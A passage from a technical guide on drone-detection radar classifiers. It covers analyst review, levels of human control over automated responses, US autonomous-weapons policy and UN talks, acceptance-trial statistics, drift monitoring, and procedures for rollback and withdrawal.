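An explanation helps if the analyst can check it against the signal, as with an outline around the rotor lines in a spectrogram. The analyst can't check a sentence such as "movement typical of a drone" in this way, and it may only make a wrong label more persuasive.

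Supervisors can slip recorded drone tracks into the live queue to measure how many the analysts miss. These seeded cases also make targets less rare, which should help analysts catch the real ones. At the site with one drone a week and 1,344 false alarms, making one alert in ten a target would take 150 seeded cases and seven and a half hours of analysts' time. A small set gives only a rough measure. If analysts miss three of 30 cases, their true miss rate could be anywhere from 2% to 27%. The software must withdraw each case as soon as the analyst answers, before anyone can act on it, and should stop adding cases when the queue builds up.

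Mackworth's volunteers missed more signals after the first half-hour of watching a pointer, which supports short turns at the screen. But reviewing alerts is more varied work, and details of an open case can be lost at each handover. Turns of 30 to 60 minutes with a brief overlap seem a reasonable start, and reviewers' results on seeded cases will show whether the turns are too long.

At ten alerts an hour, analysts produce 240 verdicts a day, which the team can use as training data. These verdicts cover only tracks that raised alerts, so the team should add verdicts from audited tracks that did not. If analysts saw the classifier's label before deciding, some of their verdicts will repeat its errors. The team should therefore train on verdicts that were given before the label appeared or are supported by a clear camera image, and should not label "can't tell" tracks as harmless.

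### Three levels of human control

With review before action, often called "human in the loop", the system does not act until a person approves. With supervision and a veto, or "human on the loop", the system acts unless a person stops it. With automatic action, it acts without waiting for a person. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* notes that these loop terms are not agreed legal categories.

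If the operator doesn't answer an alert in time, the system does nothing under review before action but acts under a veto. For example, if 19 of 100 alerts are drones and 81 are harmless objects, an operator who answers correctly but misses the deadline on a fifth of them would let about four drones through under review before action. Under a veto, the system would act against about 16 harmless objects.

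The time available for review is the time the object takes to arrive minus the time needed to classify it and respond. The table uses Gamekeeper's range, a classification time of nine seconds and an assumed response time of 30 seconds.

| Drone's speed | Time to cross 7.5 km | Left for people | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 metres per second | 500 s | 461 s | Full review before action |
| 200 kilometres an hour | 135 s | 96 s | A 30-second camera check before action |
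| 800 kilometres an hour | 34 s | None | Automatic warning; a longer-range sensor for anything more |

One site can use different levels of human review for different actions. A camera can turn automatically, and a siren can sound automatically if false alarms are rare enough. A jammer might switch on unless an operator vetoes it, where no friendly drones are flying. Automatic fire is hard to justify unless the site faces attacks too fast for human review and can keep friendly aircraft out of the area.

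In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked for software that leaves this choice open. According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the software should fuse radar, video, satellite and intelligence data and produce alerts with confidence scores for all three levels of control. It should deliver results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. That three-second difference could matter a great deal for an automated response, though it hardly matters to an analyst who needs three minutes. The accuracy requirement is less specific, asking only for a "significant" improvement over existing systems. A buyer should instead set a separate error limit for each level of control.

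### The argument over speed

Supporters of faster automation argue that people will be too slow and that rivals won't wait. The US military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine envisages AI starting actions while people monitor them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says AI can protect troops, make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians, and blames earlier administrations' bureaucracy for slow adoption.

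The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, warns in dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare* that opaque systems raise the risk of error and unintended escalation. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war.

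In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes an incident from 2009, when he was a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised fire, but the location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but that in close combat only a person can judge intent and context. He concedes that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as high altitude and open ocean.

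That concession doesn't apply to the crowded low-altitude airspace around a town. His own case also shows that human judgement fails when every input supports the same wrong conclusion. The argument for speed is strongest against fast uncrewed targets in airspace closed to everyone else. It is much weaker where friendly or civilian aircraft may be present, because acting faster on a wrong label only makes the mistake happen sooner.

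### US policy and the UN talks

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, trained operators, and displays that show the system's status and how to switch functions on and off. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that people can exercise this judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which may then operate on its own. The 2023 text does not require a human operator in the loop, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive there has always been one.

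The directive requires approval from three senior officials before most autonomous weapons enter formal development and again before they are fielded. It exempts some weapons that matter for drone defence, including operator-supervised systems that engage equipment rather than people to protect staffed bases from time-critical or saturation attacks. It also exempts weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include drone jammers.

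Under the directive, a weapon that cues targets to an operator counts as semi-autonomous if the operator still selects the target. Selecting "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" would qualify, but selecting a general class of targets, such as anything labelled "drone", would not. The directive does not apply to systems that aren't weapons, so it seems to leave out a stand-alone surveillance classifier. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as part of a weapon system.

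In June 2026 the White House memorandum ordered an update to these rules within 90 days and a review every year. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), so anyone applying the rules should check for a newer version. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would add records of how a system selects targets, a means of intervening, and a repository of failures and near misses.

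A shortage of staff may limit what any rule achieves. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

A week of UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that states did not commit to making it binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The forum works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Even a binding treaty might not cover most track classifiers. Under the Red Cross definition cited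 by Outlook India, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention, and a classifier that only alerts an analyst does neither.

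## Testing before use and monitoring afterwards

Before a site relies on a track classifier, it should run an acceptance trial of the whole system, including the radar, the tracker and the crew. The trial should measure how often the system raises a false alarm, how many drones it reports and how soon it reports them. Drones and false alarms are rare, so a convincing trial takes weeks. Conditions also change after the trial, so the site has to keep testing for as long as it uses the classifier.

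### What to measure

Ahmad and colleagues count at most one false alarm per harmless track. Let U_i be 1 if the system wrongly flags harmless track i at least once, and 0 if it never does. The false-alarm rate over T hours is then

$$\text{FAR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i U_i$$

If a trial counts false alarms by track, a roof fan whose track lasts all day counts once, even if the system flags it every few minutes. If the track breaks 50 times, the same fan can count 51 times. The trial should therefore also report how many alerts the crew saw, with separate figures for each site and for the busiest hour.

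Ahmad and colleagues give the example of a radar that tracks a drone for five updates, loses it, and then starts a second track that lasts four.

| Measure | Definition | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct updates | Share of updates labelled "drone" while the tracker had a track on the drone | 5 of 9, or 56% |
| Declaration rate | Share of drones labelled "drone" at least once | 1 of 1, or 100% |
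| Delay to declaration | Time from the start of a track to its first "drone" label, averaged over the tracks that got one | 0.27 s and 0.54 s, average 0.41 s |

A buyer should tighten the last two definitions. A drone counts as declared even if its only correct label comes as it reaches the runway. A better measure would count only drones that the system declares before they cross a line drawn on the map. The average delay leaves out tracks that never got the label, so a classifier that immediately recognised half of all tracks and never recognised the rest would have an average delay close to zero. Timing also restarts whenever a track breaks.

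These measures exclude any time when the tracker had no track, because Ahmad and colleagues wanted to judge the classifier alone. They considered measuring the delay from the moment a drone first became detectable, but that moment is hard to establish in complex surroundings. CEN's *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), a European test method also known as CWA 18150, instead measures the time from when the drone enters a defined area to the start of its first track. An acceptance trial should include the time without a track, so a buyer can measure from entry to the first alert and count a drone that never gets a track as a miss.

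The team should also group the results by distance and by signal-to-noise ratio. The results by distance show the crew where they can rely on the classifier at this site, and the results by signal-to-noise ratio help predict how well it will classify a smaller drone or work at a noisier site.

### The Gamekeeper trials

Ahmad and colleagues applied their measures to 25 live drone trials with Gamekeeper radars at various sites. Each recording lasted 5 to 16 minutes and contained one drone carrying a GPS recorder, with up to 6,300 tracks in all. The recordings total about four hours and more than 55,000 tracks. The drones ranged from a 0.9-kilogram DJI Mavic 2 to an Alta X of about 10 kilograms and included a fixed-wing model. More than half of the flights were over three kilometres from the radar.

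The classifier was the decision tree described earlier. It chose the more probable class, and a single wrong "drone" label counted as a false alarm.

| Measure | Average over the 25 recordings |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% |
| F1 score | 0.85 |
| Correct updates on drones | 83% |
| Average "drone" score on drones | 0.76 |
| Drones declared | 98% |
| Delay to declaration | 9.15 seconds |
| False alarms | 3.4 an hour, or 0.03 per 100 tracks |

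At that rate, a crew would have had about 82 false alarms a day, which Ahmad and colleagues consider high for some sites if radar is the only sensor. The delay is short, at about 9.1 seconds. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover 137 metres in that time, although a break in the track would make the actual delay longer.

The 97% accuracy figure doesn't match the false-alarm rate. At 3.4 an hour, there would be about 14 false alarms in four hours, so the plain share of tracks labelled correctly must have been above 99.9%. The 97% probably gives extra weight to drones, as Ahmad and colleagues suggest doing, but they don't state the weights. They also list a false-positive figure of 0.02, which can't be the share of harmless tracks the classifier flagged, because that would mean 1,100 false alarms. Nor do they explain the 98% declaration rate, which should be a multiple of 4% because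 there was one drone in each of 25 recordings.

Even the false-alarm rate is uncertain. If the alarms were independent, 14 in four hours would be compatible with a true rate between 1.9 and 5.9 an hour.

These results are best treated as historical. The review dates from 2023, the classifier is based on a method published in 2020, and Ahmad and colleagues call the algorithms experimental and warn that the results don't represent Gamekeeper's own performance. Their way of reporting results is still a useful model. They also plot the share of correct updates against false alarms per hour for a wide range of thresholds, and a buyer should ask for the same curve for current software, based on data recorded at the buyer's own site.

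### How long a trial has to last

A short trial without any false alarms proves very little. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of λ an hour, the chance of getting none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the trial leaves plausible:

$$\lambda_{max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

Four hours without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of 0.75 an hour, or 18 a day. The site needs three weeks without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a system averages at most one a week.

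This rule protects the buyer but is hard on the seller. A system that averages one false alarm every 30 days, about a quarter of the allowed rate, would still have at least one during the three weeks about half the time, and so fail. A longer trial that tolerates a few false alarms is fairer. If the site allows up to two in 44 days, a system that averages one a week still has only a 5% chance of passing, but one that averages one every 30 days has an 82% chance.

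Running one radar at each of three sites for a week would also provide three weeks of data, but only on the average false-alarm rate, which can hide one bad site. False alarms also cluster, for example when a flock of birds settles nearby. Three weeks of data from January can't show the rate during the autumn migration, so the site can accept the system provisionally in January and repeat the count in October.

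The number of test flights limits what a trial can show about drones. If the system declares all n drones, the lowest declaration rate that the result leaves plausible is

$$p_{min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 25 flights, this is 89%. The table gives the same limit for other numbers of flights, at 95% confidence.

| Test flights | Lowest plausible rate if the system misses none | If it misses one |
|---|---|---|
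| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 25 | 89% | 82% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |
| 299 | 99% | 98% |

Dividing the flights into groups weakens the evidence for each group. If the team spreads 25 flights evenly over five distance bands and the system declares every drone, the true declaration rate in any one band could still be as low as 55%. The team should therefore fly most often at the distances where a miss would matter most. Flights of the same drone on the same calm afternoon also provide less evidence than the table suggests, because they share many conditions.

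Ten drone models, five distances, four heights, four headings and three kinds of weather give 2,400 combinations of test conditions. Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering every pair of conditions, such as each model at each distance, instead of every full combination. Here that takes at least 50 flights. This method can reveal that a certain drone goes undetected at a certain distance, but it may not reveal a problem that occurs only when three conditions are combined.

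### Shortcuts, surprises and the crew

A trial should also check that the system responds to the drone and not to some other feature of the test. For SAR images, Shaya recommends that developers publish the results of background-only and target-only tests next to every accuracy figure. These tests take two extra training runs per setting. A buyer usually can't retrain a seller's model but can ask for these results with the bid.

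A sham flight applies the same control in the field. The test crew drives to the launch point and switches on the controller and the GPS recorder, but leaves the drone on the ground. If the system reports a drone, it may be reacting to the crew's radio or vehicle, or to a harmless object nearby. Repeating the sham flight several times helps show whether the report was a coincidence or the system has learned to react to the crew's equipment.

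At least one test site should be new to the developer, and the testers should keep some of the drone models secret until the trial. They should report the results for those models separately. If a system identifies the drone in all 50 flights of familiar models and in none of nine flights of unfamiliar ones, its overall identification rate is still 85%.

The crew should work ordinary shifts without knowing when a test drone will fly. Spreading 59 flights at random over three weeks gives an average of about one every eight and a half hours. Real drones are rarer than that at many sites, but this is much closer to normal duty than ten flights in a morning with everyone watching the screen. The trial can then measure the time from the drone's entry to the analyst's correct decision, and count the drones that the software flagged but the analyst dismissed. Someone outside the crew must know the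 schedule and be able to stop any jamming, shooting or airspace closure.

### What the published methods require

CEN's method covers complete systems for detecting, tracking and identifying drones, and treats each system as a black box. Testers fly scripted routes while the system records its output. In one sample script, a DJI Matrice 300 flies along a land border at 100 metres and 20 metres per second. Every drone should carry the same model of GPS recorder, and all clocks should be synchronised closely enough to compare positions at the same instant.

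The method's list of test conditions is thorough, including drones that start behind trees or buildings, reflections from water and glass, a falcon in the flight zone, and periods with no drone at all. It proposes at least 20 simultaneous targets for testing a system's limits. Testers also log the weather because, according to the method, manufacturers' data sheets generally don't mention the weather during their own tests. Radars that might interfere with one another take turns, so two competing radars may face different birds and wind. Alternating them over several days would make the comparison fairer.

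CEN calculates an "equivalent" radar cross-section by multiplying a drone's height by its diameter, which ignores material and viewing angle. It defines the false-alarm rate as the share of all alarms that are false (1 minus precision), so testers can lower it by flying more drones. If a system raised 14 false alarms and correctly declared 25 drones in four hours, the rate would be 36%. With 100 correctly declared drones and the same 14 false alarms in that time, it would be 12%. Buyers who use this method should also count false alarms per hour.

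The US military's rules are broader. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of many kinds of AI-enabled system, with a focus on models trained from labelled examples. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government teams that test systems during development. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon-sponsored information centre, manuals set out what programmes must do and guidebooks describe how to do it.

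| | CEN method | Department of Defense manual | Department of Defense guidebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary; not an official European standard | Binding on the military programmes it covers | Advice |
| Main test evidence | Scripted flights with GPS records | Operational tests, plus a data set hidden from the developers | Checks of the data, the model and the integrated system |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Tests at the actual site | The hidden data must include examples unlike the training data | Denser and wider coverage of conditions than usual |
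| Operators | Trials with no operator or with one | Tests whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour | Tests whether operators trust the system appropriately |
| After the first test | Updates the score after each new test | Monitoring plan, drift detection and criteria for retesting | Repeats tests after changes to the model |

The manual's most useful idea for a track classifier is a hidden data set, which should grow over time and share no examples with the developers' data. Without one, a developer who tries 20 versions on the same recordings and keeps the best will have selected partly for luck. The manual calls for measures such as accuracy, precision and recall but sets no limit on false alarms per hour, so each programme has to set its own. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correspond directly to how a system performs in operation.

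According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A small change in the input can produce a very different output, so engineers can't safely estimate performance between two tested conditions, and retraining changes the model itself. One partial remedy is metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. A radar team could shift the compass bearing of every motion track by 90 degrees and check that the labels stay the same. This needs no ground truth, so the team could use all 8,000 tracks an hour. But a model that labeled every track a bird would also pass, so the test can supplement flights with real drones but can't replace them.

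A sensible approach for a drone radar combines CEN's flight procedures, the manual's use of hidden data and monitoring, and a limit on false alarms per hour set for each site.

### Drift alarms and late labels

Once the system is in use, its performance can change with the season, the sensor or the drones that people fly. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that such drift may be gradual or sudden and advises programmes to keep their test teams and tools after fielding. Software can watch for drift by comparing current tracks with those from the acceptance trial. One common measure, the population stability index, divides the tracks into bins, for example by score:

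$$PSI = \sum_b (q_b - p_b)\,\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b}$$

Here p_b is the share of tracks in bin b during the trial and q_b is the share now. If weak echoes rise from 30% to 45% of tracks while medium ones fall from 50% to 40% and strong ones from 20% to 15%, the index is about 0.10. But if the share of tracks that score high enough to trigger an alert rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the index is only 0.002, although the crew gets three times as many alerts. A site should therefore track alerts per hour directly and use the index for inputs such as speed, height and signal-to-noise ratio.

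Drift alarms also need a limit on their combined false-alarm rate. A site that monitors 50 quantities and sets each alarm to go off by chance on 1% of days will average one false drift alarm every two days. The site should also compare each quantity with the previous month and with a fixed baseline for the same season, because a slow decline never triggers an alarm if the baseline moves with the data.

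None of these alarms reliably detects missed drones. At a site with one drone a week, a few more misses hardly change the number of alerts. Regular test flights are more reliable. With one test flight a week, a system that still catches 95% of drones will miss three or more of 13 in only about 2% of quarters. If its detection rate has dropped to 70%, it will miss that many in about 80% of quarters. This check takes a full quarter, so the site should add flights when a new type of drone appears in the area or the radar's settings change.

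Labels for ordinary alerts often arrive late. An analyst may settle most cases within minutes, but a police report or an audit of dismissed tracks can take weeks. Suppose analysts have settled 200 of a day's 240 alerts and 36 of those were drones. So far 18% of the settled alerts were real, but the final figure for the day could be between 15% and 32%, depending on the 40 open cases. The open cases are also likely to include the faintest objects, so the settled ones may not be typical. The team should record each result under the day the track appeared, not the day it was labelled, and compare weeks only after each has had the same waiting period, such as 30 days.

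### Updates, rollback and withdrawal

Before installing an update, the team should run it on old recordings. Ahmad and colleagues describe how this works for Gamekeeper, which has a complete digital copy of its processing chain. Engineers can record the raw signal from each receiver element and reprocess it with changed detection, tracking or classification software.

The archive used to compare the old and new versions should include every test flight, past false alarms, bird migration, storms and some uneventful days. The team should set both versions to produce the same number of false alarms per hour and then look at the drones that only one of them catches. If the new version catches six drones that the old one missed and misses one that the old one caught, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, because two equally good versions would produce a result at least that favourable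 to the new one about 6% of the time.

Replaying archived data can't reproduce conditions that nobody has recorded, and developers who test on the same archive repeatedly will gradually fit the software to it. The new version should therefore also run on live data for a week or more, with its alerts hidden from the crew, who continue to use the old version. Comparing the two versions shows how the number of alerts would change.

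The Department of Defense's manual tells test organisations to support several capabilities, including a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. For a track classifier, the site has to save the model together with its threshold, calibration, filters and tracker version, since an old model may not work properly with a new tracker's output. The crew should practise the switch. Rollback can undo a bad update, but it doesn't help when the surroundings have changed, because the old version has to work in the same new conditions.

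The site should decide before the first day of use which findings will restrict or end the classifier's role. The limits depend on its error budget, but a plan might look like this:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A new version does worse than the old one | Return to the old version |
| False alarms exceed the limit for an automatic response, such as a siren | Require a person's approval for that response |
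| The system misses three of 13 weekly test flights | Repeat the flights within days and add searches by camera or radio receiver |
| The system repeatedly misses one type of drone | Warn the crew and assign another sensor to look for that type |
| The radar has a fault or someone has changed its settings | Disregard the scores until a test flight confirms them |
| No available version meets the error budget | Withdraw the classifier |

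If a site withdraws the classifier, its crew must sort the tracks in some other way. A camera operator who takes 30 seconds per object can check 120 an hour, or 1.5% of 8,000 tracks. The site therefore needs a fallback it has already tested, such as simple speed and height rules over a smaller area, extra sensors and staff, or fewer flights at an airport. It should also name a person on every shift who can withdraw the classifier without waiting for the developer to agree.
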